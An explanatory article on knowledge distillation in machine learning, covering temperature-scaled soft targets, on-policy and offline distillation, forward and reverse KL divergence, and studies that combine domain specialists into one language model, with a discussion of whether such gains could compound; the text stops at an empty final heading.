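# Knowledge distillation across domains and whether its gains compound

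## Distillation, transfer and compounding defined

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers first used it to shrink models. Bergmann's *What is knowledge distillation?* traces the method to a 2006 paper in which Caruana and colleagues used an ensemble of hundreds of classifiers to label a large dataset, then trained a single neural network on those labels. The network matched the ensemble's performance at about a thousandth of its size. Developers of large language models now also make several copies of one model, train each copy further in a field such as mathematics, coding or tool use, and distil the copies into a single model.

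Unlike compression, this newer use of distillation raises the question of whether progress in AI could compound. It might if one model can take on many skills and those skills make the next ones easier to acquire. The answer depends on several claims that are easy to confuse.

### What a teacher's probabilities contain

A classifier gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Ordinary training compares those probabilities with one correct label. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) pointed out that the probabilities of the wrong answers hold information that the label lacks. For example, a good image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still many times more likely to do so than to mistake it for a carrot.

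The trouble is that a good teacher gives wrong answers probabilities so close to zero that they barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the logits vᵢ by a temperature T before applying softmax:

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the usual softmax, and a higher T flattens the distribution. Suppose a teacher gives a photograph of a BMW the logits 8 for car, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. A half-trained student gives the same photograph 4, 0 and 0, so it recognises the car but assigns the two wrong answers equal probability.

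| | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher, T = 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| Teacher, T = 4 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Student, T = 1 | 0.965 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Student, T = 4 | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |

The distillation loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, has a part for the teacher's probabilities and a part for the label:

loss = α × T² × H(p, q) + (1 − α) × H(y, q′)

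Here p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T, y is the label, and q′ is the student's distribution at temperature 1. H is cross-entropy, H(a, b) = −Σᵢ aᵢ log bᵢ. The factor T² compensates for the gradients from the soft part, which shrink as 1/T². Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a much lower weight on the label. With T = 4 and α = 0.9, the example gives H(p, q) = 0.886 and H(y, q′) = 0.036, so the loss is 0.9 × 16 × 0.886 + 0.1 × 0.036, or about 12.76.

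The size of that number means little. What matters is which way it pushes the student's logits. The gradient of the soft part, with the T² included, is T(q − p), which comes to −0.36 for car, −0.13 for garbage truck and +0.49 for carrot. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the student's logit for garbage truck and lowers the one for carrot. The label alone would lower both by the same amount. (At T = 1 the two parts merge, as *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) notes, into a cross-entropy against a blend of the label and the teacher's probabilities.)

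Hinton and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained on labels alone made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's soft probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. It misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its bias against answering "3" was too strong. After they corrected that bias, which is a single number, the network got 98.6% of the threes right. They chose the correction that gave the best result on the test set, so the figure is somewhat optimistic, but adjusting one number cannot by itself enable a network to recognize a 3.

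### Fixed text and on-policy text

A language model works like a classifier that runs over and over. At each step it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, given the text so far. Distillation can therefore compare teacher and student at every position of an answer, and this brings in a choice that image classifiers do not have, namely who writes the answer. In the notation of Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, slightly simplified, the loss is

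loss = average over answers y ∼ ρ of (1/N) Σₙ D(teacher, student at position n)

where N is the length of the answer, D measures how far apart the two distributions are, and ρ is whichever model writes the text. In offline distillation, which many papers call off-policy, the text is fixed in advance and usually comes from the teacher. The student may see the teacher's full probabilities or only the words. In on-policy distillation the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token of it.

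In offline distillation, a student model is trained on its teacher's text, so it sees only situations that a strong model gets into. When it later makes an early mistake that the teacher would not have made, it ends up in situations it was not trained on. On-policy distillation addresses this by grading each step of the student's own output. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares offline distillation to watching a grandmaster, whose positions a novice rarely reaches. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers, is more like playing without a coach and hearing only who won.

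In one of the company's examples, a small student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The grading gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it was entirely predictable from that reasoning.

*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on students of 77 million to 800 million parameters. On average, the students improved on their starting point 2.1 times as much as with older distillation methods in summarisation, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic reasoning. On-policy distillation can also take much less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines cites figures from Qwen3's developers for the AIME'24 mathematics benchmark,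 where reinforcement learning took an offline-distilled model from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The D in the loss is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. It is not symmetric, so it comes in two versions. With p for the teacher and q for the student:

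forward KL = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

reverse KL = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

Forward KL weights each option by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalizes the student for neglecting options to which the teacher assigns high probability. Reverse KL weights each option by the student's own probability, so it penalizes the student for producing options to which the teacher assigns low probability but, as *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains, not for missing good options it never produces.

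Suppose a teacher gives two good openings a probability of 0.49 each and a bad one 0.02. The student is too small to copy this exactly, and can either spread its probability evenly across the openings or settle on one good opening.

| Student's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL favours the student that spreads its choices evenly, even though that student chooses the bad opening a third of the time, while reverse KL favours the student that has dropped one of the good openings. Minimising the soft part of the 2015 loss is equivalent to minimising forward KL, because cross-entropy equals forward KL plus a constant that depends only on the teacher. In the BMW example, the cross-entropy of 0.886 is the sum of a divergence of 0.054 and a constant of 0.832.

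Practitioners tend to pair forward KL with offline text and reverse KL with on-policy text, but the two choices can be made separately. Piskorz and colleagues varied them independently when distilling 8-billion-parameter teachers into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning. The best average accuracy was 72% with on-policy text and 73% with offline text. Forward KL stayed between 71% and 73% in every configuration, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. On-policy text did not protect the student's older abilities. Scores on seven unrelated benchmarks moved by at most 1.3 percentage points at a low learning rate (the size of each training step) and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a high one, with only modest differences between on-policy and offline text. On-policy text did help on harder versions of the arithmetic task.

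These results seem to conflict with those of Agarwal and colleagues, perhaps partly because the offline methods differed. The main offline methods in the earlier work used either the teacher's text without its probabilities or its probabilities on reference answers, whereas Piskorz and colleagues gave their offline students both the teacher's text and its full probabilities. Their students are small and their training runs short, so the finding may not carry over to the largest models. It is still a good reason not to assume that on-policy text explains every success of a method that uses it.

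### Domains, specialists and transfer

*A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) lists four ways in which two domains can differ: in the kind of input, in the set of possible labels, in how often each input occurs, and in which label goes with which input. A language model's inputs and outputs are always text, so its domains differ mainly in the last two ways. A domain is then a family of tasks, such as mathematics or booking flights through a website, with its own mix of prompts and its own standard for a good answer.

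A specialist is a copy of a model that has been trained further in one domain. Hinton and colleagues used the word in 2015 for image classifiers that started from a general model's weights and learned to separate easily confused classes, such as kinds of mushroom. The language-model specialists in *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) also start from one shared checkpoint, a saved state of the model's weights.

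Transfer is the change in performance in one domain caused by training in another. It can be negative. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, made the notion exact with a "negative transfer gap":

gap = R(A(S, T)) − R(A(∅, T))

R is the error in the target domain, A is the learning algorithm, S is the data from the other domain and T is the data from the target domain. A positive gap means the outside data did harm. The algorithm has to be the same in both terms, or a difference between algorithms will be mistaken for an effect of the data. The sign of the gap also depends on how much target data there is. Almost any related data is better than guessing when there is no target data, but even slightly different data can hurt when there is plenty.

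A common shortcut with language models is to score one model on domain B before and after training it on domain A. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) does this with a 4-billion-parameter model and six social tasks. Training on Craigslist price negotiation raised the model's score on Marketplace, another price-negotiation task, from 0.174 to 0.491. Training on a calendar task sharply lowered its scores on Craigslist and job interviews. The effect also depends on the starting model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning on identical mathematics data moved the scores of a Qwen3 model and a Gemma-3 model in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics.

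Three claims tend to run together at this point, and each needs its own test:

- **A student acquires a teacher's skill.** The test is to score both in the teacher's domain.
- **A skill helps in an untrained domain.** This is transfer, and the test domain must be one that the training did not reach, directly or through the teacher.
- **A learner becomes better at learning.** This concerns sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given level in a new task. The test is to teach the old and the new model the same unfamiliar thing and count the examples.

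The MNIST threes show how easily distillation can be mistaken for transfer. The student recognised threes even though its own training data contained none. The teacher had been trained on many threes, and the student learned about them indirectly, from the probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" on images of other digits.

Transfer can also occur without better learning. Suppose training in Python raises a model's score in another programming language from 40 to 55, which is transfer. The old and new versions are then trained on an invented notation in which both start at zero. If each needs 10,000 examples to reach a score of 50, the new version knows more but learns no faster.

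### Compounding and its three outcomes

A gain compounds when it makes the next gain larger or easier to achieve. Even then, growth can fade, hold steady or accelerate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that growth fades if a 1% higher level of technology raises the next improvement by less than 1%, holds steady if it raises it by exactly 1%, and accelerates if it raises it by more. The last three rows below use 0.5%, 1% and 2% for these cases, in arbitrary units.

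| | Level at the start and after each round | Growth per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No compounding | 100, 120, 140, 160, 180 | 20%, 16.7%, 14.3%, 12.5% |
| Fading | 100, 120, 141.9, 165.7, 191.5 | 20%, 18.3%, 16.8%, 15.5% |
| Steady | 100, 120, 144, 172.8, 207.4 | 20% throughout |
| Accelerating | 100, 120, 148.8, 193.1, 267.6 | 20%, 24%, 29.8%, 38.6% |

In the fading row, each gain is larger than the one before, but growth still slows. So evidence that AI helps build better AI is not enough to determine which row describes the world. Early data may not be enough either, because after two rounds the highest level in the table is only about 6% above the lowest, a difference that a noisy benchmark could hide.

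A series can also accelerate because of outside causes, such as more researchers or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining only when progress speeds up without growth in such inputs. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because its meaning varies. Two of them explain in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that some writers apply the phrase to any feedback from a model's abilities to its successors, while others keep it for fully autonomous or faster-than-exponential growth.

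### The argument in four premises

The case that distillation across domains could lead to self-sustaining acceleration needs a chain of premises.

1. Distillation can put the skills of many domains into one model at little loss.
2. Training in some domains helps in others.
3. These gains make later learning, or AI research itself, more productive.
4. Each round's gain outweighs the rising difficulty of the next.

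The premises do not all depend on one another equally. AI research is a domain, and developers can train a model directly in coding or in running experiments, so premise 3 could hold through research even if premise 2 were mostly false. Premise 1 could be entirely true and yield only a more convenient product, with one model replacing six.

Premise 4 matters most because it separates the last row of the table from the fading one. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that growth becomes explosive if technological and economic feedback together overcome the diminishing returns to new ideas. The historical record is discouraging here. Cunningham and colleagues recount that steady progress has taken ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. However, those industries did not make products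 that could do the research.

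## How specialist models are distilled into one

Premise 1 rests on multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), in which one student answers prompts from many domains and the specialist for each domain scores its answers. Reinforcement learning in mathematics, code and other fields calls for different data, rewards and settings. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Teacher Assignment* that developers therefore usually run each kind of training separately, instead of training a single model on everything at once, and end up with several models when users want one.

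There is also some evidence that pooling the data works less well. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, trained one vision-language model on example answers from five domains together, and it scored below the matching specialist in all five. (The specialists also had a stage of reinforcement learning, so the comparison flatters them somewhat.)

### The procedure step by step

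1. Developers train the specialists from one checkpoint. The student usually starts from it too.
2. The student writes an answer to a prompt that carries a domain label.
3. The specialist for that domain assigns a probability to each token that the student chose.
4. The training program compares that probability with the student's own.
5. The program adjusts the student's weights, so that tokens the specialist rated higher than the student did become more likely and the others less likely. The student then writes fresh answers and the cycle repeats.

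The comparison in step 4 gives every token an advantage:

Aₜ = log p_teacher(yₜ | hₜ) − log p_student(yₜ | hₜ)

Here yₜ is the token at position t and hₜ is the prompt plus everything the student has written so far. Suppose the student starts a line of algebra with a token that it gave a probability of 0.60, while the mathematics specialist gives that token 0.15. The advantage is log(0.15/0.60), or −1.39, so training makes the token less likely. If the student had given it 0.30 and the specialist 0.90, the advantage would be +1.10. Averaged over all the tokens the student might have chosen, the advantage is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, so increasing it brings the student's predictions closer to the specialist's.

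The formula has no term for whether the final answer is right, so a student trained this way learns to imitate the specialist, including its mistakes. The language model Motif 3 was trained with automatic grading switched off at this stage, according to its technical report, *Motif 3* (2026).

When a task involves tools, the text also contains search results or program output that the student did not write. *SAIL* (2026), a paper on agents for scientific work, leaves these out of the loss so that the student learns only from its own tokens. Developers must also decide how much of the specialist's distribution to use. Scoring only the chosen token, as in Motif 3, takes little compute but discards the specialist's probabilities for the other tokens. In an experiment by Chang and colleagues, 50 updates with this single-token signal raised a student's average score by 0.5 points, while comparing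 the probabilities of 16 or more tokens at each position raised it by 1.7 to 2.0.

### From game-playing agents to language models

The idea of merging specialists by distillation comes from work on agents that play games. In *Policy Distillation* (2015), Rusu and colleagues at DeepMind trained separate networks on different Atari games and distilled them into one network that could play them all. The combined agent outperformed both its single-game teachers and an agent trained on the games jointly. In *Distral* (2017), Teh and colleagues gave each task its own policy (a rule for choosing actions) and trained a shared policy to approximate the centre of these. A penalty kept each task's policy close to the shared one, so what one policy learned could reach the others while they were still learning. In MOPD, by contrast, the specialists finish learning before the student starts.

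Several recent language models use MOPD. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the South Korean company Upstage trained twelve specialists for its 250-billion-parameter model on scenarios that include conversational tool use, coding and office work. Motif 3 combines seven specialists, and the coding model KAT-Coder-V2.5 combines five. The finished models' benchmark scores are limited evidence of how well MOPD works, because they also reflect the data, the architecture and everything else that went into each model. Liang and colleagues complain that industrial reports describe their pipelines but offer little analysis of why the design choices work or how to diagnose failures. That analysis has to come from controlled experiments, which show that the plain procedure can fail badly.

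### Unequal feedback from different specialists

Li and colleagues tested MOPD on Qwen3.5, Alibaba's family of open models, at 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. At each size, they used reinforcement learning to make one specialist each for mathematics, code and instruction following (obeying explicit constraints, such as a word limit). They trained the student for 80 updates on 900 prompts from each domain. They then gave it two public tests per domain, once with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer and once with 16,384.

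At every size, the combined student failed to beat the best student taught by a single specialist. It lost the most in mathematics, where it kept only 14–32% of the mathematics specialist's gain over the starting model at the 8,192-token limit and none at the longer limit. A student taught by that specialist alone kept 87–96% of the gain at the shorter limit, so the specialist could teach well, and the loss appeared only when the other two specialists also taught.

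The cause seems to be that the feedback differs in size between domains. On a sample of answers from the starting 4-billion-parameter student, the feedback values (advantages) for mathematics had a standard deviation of 0.31, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.4 between the probabilities the teacher and student give a token. For instruction following it was above 1.1, or a factor of at least 3. All three domains adjust the same weights, so the domain with the largest advantages can dominate. For this student, instruction following supplied 94% of the combined gradient (the direction in which training moves the weights), code 5% and mathematics 1%.

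Instruction following dominated the gradient even though its answers were so short that they made up about 1% of the tokens. The loss averages over the tokens in each answer before averaging over answers, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. This explains only a small part of the dominance, since instruction following would still have supplied 88% of the gradient if every token had counted equally. Its signal was also the least reliable. Li and colleagues split the prompts in each domain into two halves and compared the gradients from each half, using a measure that is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The result was 0.89 for mathematics and 0.41 for instruction following.

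Their remedy multiplies every advantage in a domain by one number:

w_d = σ_all / σ_d, kept between 0.25 and 4

where σ_d is the standard deviation of the advantages in domain d and σ_all is the standard deviation over the whole batch. The rule amplifies feedback that varies little and damps feedback that varies a lot. In the first batch at 4 billion parameters, the ratio σ_d/σ_all was 0.50 for mathematics, 1.23 for code and 2.93 for instruction following, which gives multipliers of 2.01, 0.81 and 0.34. With these weights the share of instruction following in the starting student's gradient drops from 94% to 64%, and the share of mathematics rises from 1% to 16%.

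| Average over six tests (%), 16,384-token limit | 2B | 4B | 9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 24.0 | 47.7 | 57.1 |
| Best student of a single specialist | 28.8 | 50.9 | 58.5 |
| Plain MOPD | 26.6 | 50.3 | 58.4 |
| Rescaled MOPD | 29.0 | 52.5 | 59.6 |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 32.7 | 53.2 | 60.5 |
| Offline distillation | 32.9 | 55.9 | 62.6 |

Rescaling beat plain MOPD at every size with each of three random seeds, by an average of 2.3, 2.0 and 1.1 points from the smallest model to the largest. At the 8,192-token limit, it raised the share of the mathematics gain that was kept to 61–90%. Reducing the weight of instruction following alone achieved most of this improvement at the two smaller sizes and raised mathematics by about 3 points. Doubling the weight of mathematics alone helped much less, so the loss in mathematics came mostly from instruction following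 crowding it out. The exact formula may not matter much, since fixed weights did just as well at 4 and 9 billion parameters.

The problem does not always arise. In an earlier experiment with a Qwen3 model, plain MOPD already transferred a good deal of mathematical ability, and rescaling changed the average by 0.02 points. In the last two rows of the table, both simpler methods beat plain and rescaled MOPD at every size.

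### Merging weights without training

Models that descend from one checkpoint have weights that correspond one to one, so it is possible to combine them by arithmetic. Task arithmetic takes the difference between each specialist φₖ and the checkpoint θ₀ and adds the differences back:

θ = θ₀ + λ Σₖ (φₖ − θ₀)

where λ sets the strength (it is 1 in the table above). Another option is simply to average the models. Either way the result costs almost nothing, but it applies the changes made for mathematics to prompts about code as well, where they may do damage.

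Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, reduce this interference by taking account of the inputs that each specialist actually meets. Each specialist answers a few hundred problems from its own domain and then reads its answers back, while a program records what enters every layer. For each layer, the method looks for the weight matrix whose outputs come closest to both specialists' outputs on their own inputs. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

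W = W₀ + (Σ Δ_d G_d)(Σ G_d)⁻¹

W₀ is the layer's original weight matrix, Δ_d is the change that specialist d made to it, and G_d is the average of xxᵀ over the inputs x that specialist d receives. Real models fall somewhere between two extremes. If the two specialists received identical inputs, the formula would average their changes, and if their inputs had no directions in common, it would reproduce both specialists perfectly.

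On Olmo 3 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the merged model averaged 61.1% over five mathematics and two code benchmarks, compared with 59.8% for the mathematics specialist and 53.6% for the code specialist. Its average was higher largely because each specialist is weak in the other's field. Compared with the matching specialist on each benchmark, the merged model scored lower on five, the same on one and 0.7 points higher on one. It kept about 94% of the specialists' gains, even though the method never trains the combined model.

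Merging works so well partly because reinforcement learning had barely moved the specialists' weights. Yang and colleagues put the typical change at about one step of the 16-bit number format in which developers release such models. Specialists whose weights have moved further are harder to merge, but a merged model can still be a good starting point for distillation. Chang and colleagues averaged the weight changes of five vision-language specialists, which raised the score from 58.1 to 67.6 before any further training. A student that started from the original model needed 200 MOPD updates to reach the same score. Fifty updates from the merged model raised the score to 69.8, compared with an average of 70.9 for the best specialist in each domain.

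### Specialists that have moved far from the student

Liang and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, combined six specialists that differed considerably more from the student. Each went through large-scale supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on written answers, and then reinforcement learning. The six domains were instruction following, image and video perception, business tasks that require tools, business understanding, general reasoning and domain reasoning.

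The researchers measured the distance between the student and the specialist by counting how many of the student's 32 most likely tokens at each position were also among the specialist's 32. The overlap ranged from 69% in general reasoning to 86% in perception. Where the overlap is low, the two models tend to continue the same text differently, and the student has trouble using the specialist's scores.

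Their main measure is the recovery rate, the share of the specialists' average gain that the combined model keeps:

recovery = (combined model − original student) / (specialists − original student)

The original student averaged 70.10, the specialists 73.67 in their own domains, and the final model 73.57. The final model therefore kept 3.47 of the specialists' 3.57-point gain, or 97.2%. Liang and colleagues report 97.0%, which is what the unrounded averages give. The last column below shows this percentage for each domain.

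| | Original student | Specialist | Combined model | Gain kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction following | 71.70 | 75.73 | 75.60 | 97% |
| Perception | 59.30 | 61.63 | 62.90 | 155% |
| Business tasks with tools | 72.90 | 74.56 | 74.30 | 84% |
| Business understanding | 76.94 | 81.33 | 80.90 | 90% |
| General reasoning | 75.26 | 79.22 | 78.90 | 92% |
| Domain reasoning | 64.50 | 69.57 | 68.80 | 85% |
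| Average | 70.10 | 73.67 | 73.57 | 97% |

Some losses don't show in the average because a surplus in perception offsets shortfalls in other domains. If the perception score were capped at its specialist's score, the recovery rate would be 91%. Recovery rates for single domains are unreliable. The specialist for business tasks gained only 1.66 points, so half a point of noise would move its recovery rate by 30 percentage points. This is why Liang and colleagues calculate the rate from averages.

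Given the same pools of prompts and the same training budget, plain MOPD recovered 30.0% of the gain. The best weight-merging method, TIES, which keeps the largest weight changes and resolves sign conflicts between them, recovered 42.3%. Offline distillation recovered 24.2% when the student trained on the specialists' probabilities and 10.7% when it trained only on their correct answers. The strongest earlier version of MOPD recovered 79.8%.

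Consolidation, the main stage of the new recipe, took the student to 91.3%. Liang and colleagues then removed its parts one at a time.

| Part | What it does | Recovery without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merged start | The student begins as the average of the original student and all six specialists | 71.4% |
| Query selection | Training favours prompts on which the specialist does better than the original student | 77.4% |
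| Self teacher | A frozen copy of the merged start scores answers to prompts that the original student could already handle | 60.8% |
| Balanced loss | Every teacher has equal weight, whatever the length or number of its answers | 60.7% |

Starting the student from the merged model raised its overlap with every specialist by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, which made each specialist's scores easier to learn from. The merged model would have been poor as a final model, with a recovery of 24.1%. Without the self teacher to anchor it, the student kept drifting from its starting point and lost much of its existing ability.

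A falling distillation loss is weak evidence that skill is moving from teacher to student. In the query selection comparison, the student had a lower loss and a higher overlap with random prompts than with selected ones, but it recovered less skill. This is probably because the student and specialist already agree on most random prompts, which leaves little to learn from them. Similarly, Chang and colleagues found that benchmark scores levelled off after about 50 updates while the loss kept falling.

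Balance mattered as much here as it did for Li and colleagues, but the imbalance was in the opposite direction. When every token counted equally, long answers dominated training. Business tasks with tools took the largest share of the training signal, yet the model still ended up worse at them than the original student. Balancing is not always necessary, though. Chang and colleagues got good results counting every token equally, and when they tried three balancing mechanisms from an earlier method, the average score fell from 69.0 to 68.5. Their merge had closed 74% of the gap to the specialists before distillation began, which may have limited the harm an imbalance could do.

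After consolidation, general reasoning still lagged, and further distillation barely improved it. Liang and colleagues therefore averaged the general specialist's weights into the student a second time. This raised the overlap in general reasoning from 77% to 86% but lowered it in domain reasoning from 85% to 78%, so they brought back both specialists as teachers for ten more updates. A frozen copy of the student was the teacher for the other four domains. On a benchmark of olympiad mathematics, the score rose from 73.25 to 82.60, close to the specialist's 85.00, while scores in business understanding and domain reasoning each fell by about a point. The refinement took 35 GPU hours, compared with 550 for consolidation.

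The recipe also worked on public models and data, recovering 97.5% of the gain with five specialists based on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Plain MOPD recovered 71.0%, far more than its 30.0% in the Kuaishou experiment, so that earlier result is not necessarily typical.

### Why offline distillation fails in one study and wins in another

The two studies can be compared on one scale by applying the recovery formula to the scores Li and colleagues published for the longer answer limit. The table shows the best merging method and the best offline method from each experiment.

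| Recovery rate (%) | Weight merging | Offline distillation | Plain MOPD | Improved MOPD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liang and colleagues, six specialists | 42.3 | 24.2 | 30.0 | 97.0 |
| Liang and colleagues, five specialists | 26.1 | 51.8 | 71.0 | 97.5 |
| Li and colleagues, 2B | 107 | 109 | 32 | 61 |
| Li and colleagues, 4B | 86 | 128 | 41 | 76 |
| Li and colleagues, 9B | 74 | 120 | 27 | 53 |

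Offline distillation ranks last or second to last in Liang and colleagues' experiments but first in Li and colleagues'. The experiments differ in several ways, any of which could explain part of the reversal.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the distance between specialist and student explains this result. The Qwen3.5 specialists were trained with reinforcement learning alone, which tends to leave a model close to where it started. Their answers would be fairly similar to what the student already writes, so copying them would require only small changes. The high scores for weight merging in the same rows fit this explanation. The lack of practice on the student's own mistakes should matter more when the specialist writes in a way that the student rarely would.

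The two studies' training settings also favoured different methods. Li and colleagues trained their offline student with a learning rate that started at 10⁻⁵, ten times the rate for their on-policy students. Liang and colleagues used the same rate, 10⁻⁶, for their offline baselines and their own method. This made the comparison uniform but may have left the offline students undertrained, since the best rate for copying text may differ from the best rate for on-policy distillation. Li and colleagues gave their on-policy students feedback only on the tokens the students chose. When Liang and colleagues restricted their own method in this way, recovery fell from 91.3% to 72.6%. So Liang and colleagues may have tested a rather weak version of offline distillation, and Li and colleagues a rather weak version of on-policy distillation, although Li and colleagues included offline distillation only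 as a baseline.

Data and compute also differed. Over 80 updates, the on-policy students of Li and colleagues generated about 41,000 answers of up to 8,192 tokens, and a specialist had to process every one. The offline student was trained about four times on one specialist answer to each of the 2,700 prompts. These answers could be up to 16,384 tokens long and came from models that were better at the task. For this reason, Li and colleagues caution that their scores compare whole training recipes.

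Answer length probably matters too. At 9 billion parameters, the offline student's mathematics answers averaged 5,547 tokens and the plain MOPD student's averaged 8,637. Across all six tests, the offline student reached the 16,384-token limit 1.5% of the time and the MOPD student 9.8%. A mathematics answer that stops before giving a result counts as wrong, so some of the offline student's lead may come from finishing more often. Similarly, the 9-billion-parameter mathematics specialist was 12.3 points ahead of the starting model at the shorter limit but only 4.5 points ahead at the longer one. This suggests that a good part of its training taught it to finish within the limit, which is useful but doesn't mean it can solve harder problems.

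Chang and colleagues' results lie between the two. Their merged model scored 67.6. Training it on fixed specialist answers raised the score to 68.6, while on-policy distillation from the same starting point raised it to 69.8. Nobody has yet varied distance, learning rate and the kind of feedback independently on a single set of specialists. A good first step would be to run Li and colleagues' offline recipe, with its higher learning rate, on the Kuaishou specialists. If recovery stayed near 24%, distance would be the most plausible explanation.

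### Whether the student exceeds its teachers

Whether gains compound depends heavily on whether a combined model can do things that none of its specialists could. The MOPD loss is lowest when the student matches each specialist exactly, so training does not directly push the student beyond them. If the student does outperform its specialists, the extra skill must have another source or be noise.

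In Liang and colleagues' main experiment, the final model was clearly ahead only in perception, by 1.27 points on benchmarks the company has not disclosed. Before the refinement stage, it also led in business understanding and domain reasoning by less than half a point each, but refinement removed both leads. With the five public specialists, the student scored 69.3 in tool use and its teacher scored 66.7.

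Chang and colleagues found the cause of one such case. Their student scored 57.1 in embodied understanding, which covers the kind of spatial judgement a robot needs, while its teacher, the embodied specialist, scored 56.0. On two of the domain's four benchmarks, another specialist outscored the teacher. On TreeBench, for example, the teacher scored 44.2 and the specialist in visual question answering scored 48.6. The merged model that the student started from had picked up some of this strength, and the student ended at 48.4. On RefSpatial, where the teacher was strong, the student scored 68.2 against the teacher's 70.4. The student's higher average therefore came from combining strengths that already existed in different models.

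Something similar might explain the perception result. Many problems in that study's general-reasoning benchmarks include images, so the general specialist may have had visual skills to contribute. Liang and colleagues did not test this.

The results for Li and colleagues' offline students are harder to explain. These students beat the code specialist at code at all three model sizes, scoring 52.3 to its 47.4 at 4 billion parameters. Training on mathematics and instruction-following data may have helped them with code, which would be transfer between domains. They may instead have become more consistent at solving problems the specialist could already solve. The tests measured how often a single randomly sampled answer was correct. A specialist that solves a problem in half of its attempts can produce a student that solves it nearly every time, which would raise the student's score even if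 it could solve no new problems. Distinguishing between these explanations would require giving both models many attempts at each problem and looking for problems that only the student ever solves.

Yang and colleagues present two selected cases in which their merged model succeeded where a specialist failed. It solved a competition geometry problem in three of four attempts, while the mathematics specialist settled on a wrong answer, and it passed a coding task that the code specialist failed four times. These cases do not establish that the merged model gained new ability, because they were selected and the matching specialist scored higher overall on each of the two benchmarks they come from.

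Premise 1 therefore looks largely sound as a claim about keeping skill. If the starting point, the prompts and the balance between teachers are chosen carefully, a single model can hold nearly all of what five or six specialists gained, and combining them takes little compute. However, the specialists in these experiments share an architecture and a starting checkpoint, and merging weights depends on that. Liang and colleagues have extended their recipe to dozens of specialists inside the company, and they mention that training long enough for the slowest domains then takes a lot of compute.

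There is much less evidence that distillation creates new skill. Most of the gains were already present in some specialist, which had acquired them through separate training. Distillation could still help gains compound if the combined model were a better starting checkpoint for the next set of specialists, so that they surpassed the first set or matched it with less training. Liang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both stopped after a single round, so their results don't show whether this happens.

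## When the teacher's domain differs from the student's

In multi-teacher distillation, each specialist scores answers in the domain it trained on. In a stricter case, a teacher from one domain teaches a student that will work in another. If that worked widely, a model strong in one field could help with fields it was never trained for.

### What can travel between domains

Suppose a model that sorts photographs of road vehicles teaches a student that will sort satellite images of ships. Both tasks depend on edges, shadows and metal surfaces, so the student may learn useful features by reproducing the teacher's outputs. The teacher's probabilities also contain information about which categories resemble each other, such as a car looking more like a garbage truck than a carrot, but this helps only if the new task has the same categories or closely related ones.

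A teacher can also pass on how uncertain each case is. A model is calibrated if the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. Calibration can fail in a new domain. For example, a model that is calibrated on daylight photographs may be right only half the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70% on night photographs.

Distillation can't supply facts that neither the teacher nor the student's data contain. A vehicle classifier trained without images of frigates can't provide information about what a frigate looks like. If the same input has different labels in the two domains, the teacher's answer is wrong in the student's domain, and a student that copies it more closely will do worse.

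### How far the student's error can be from the teacher's

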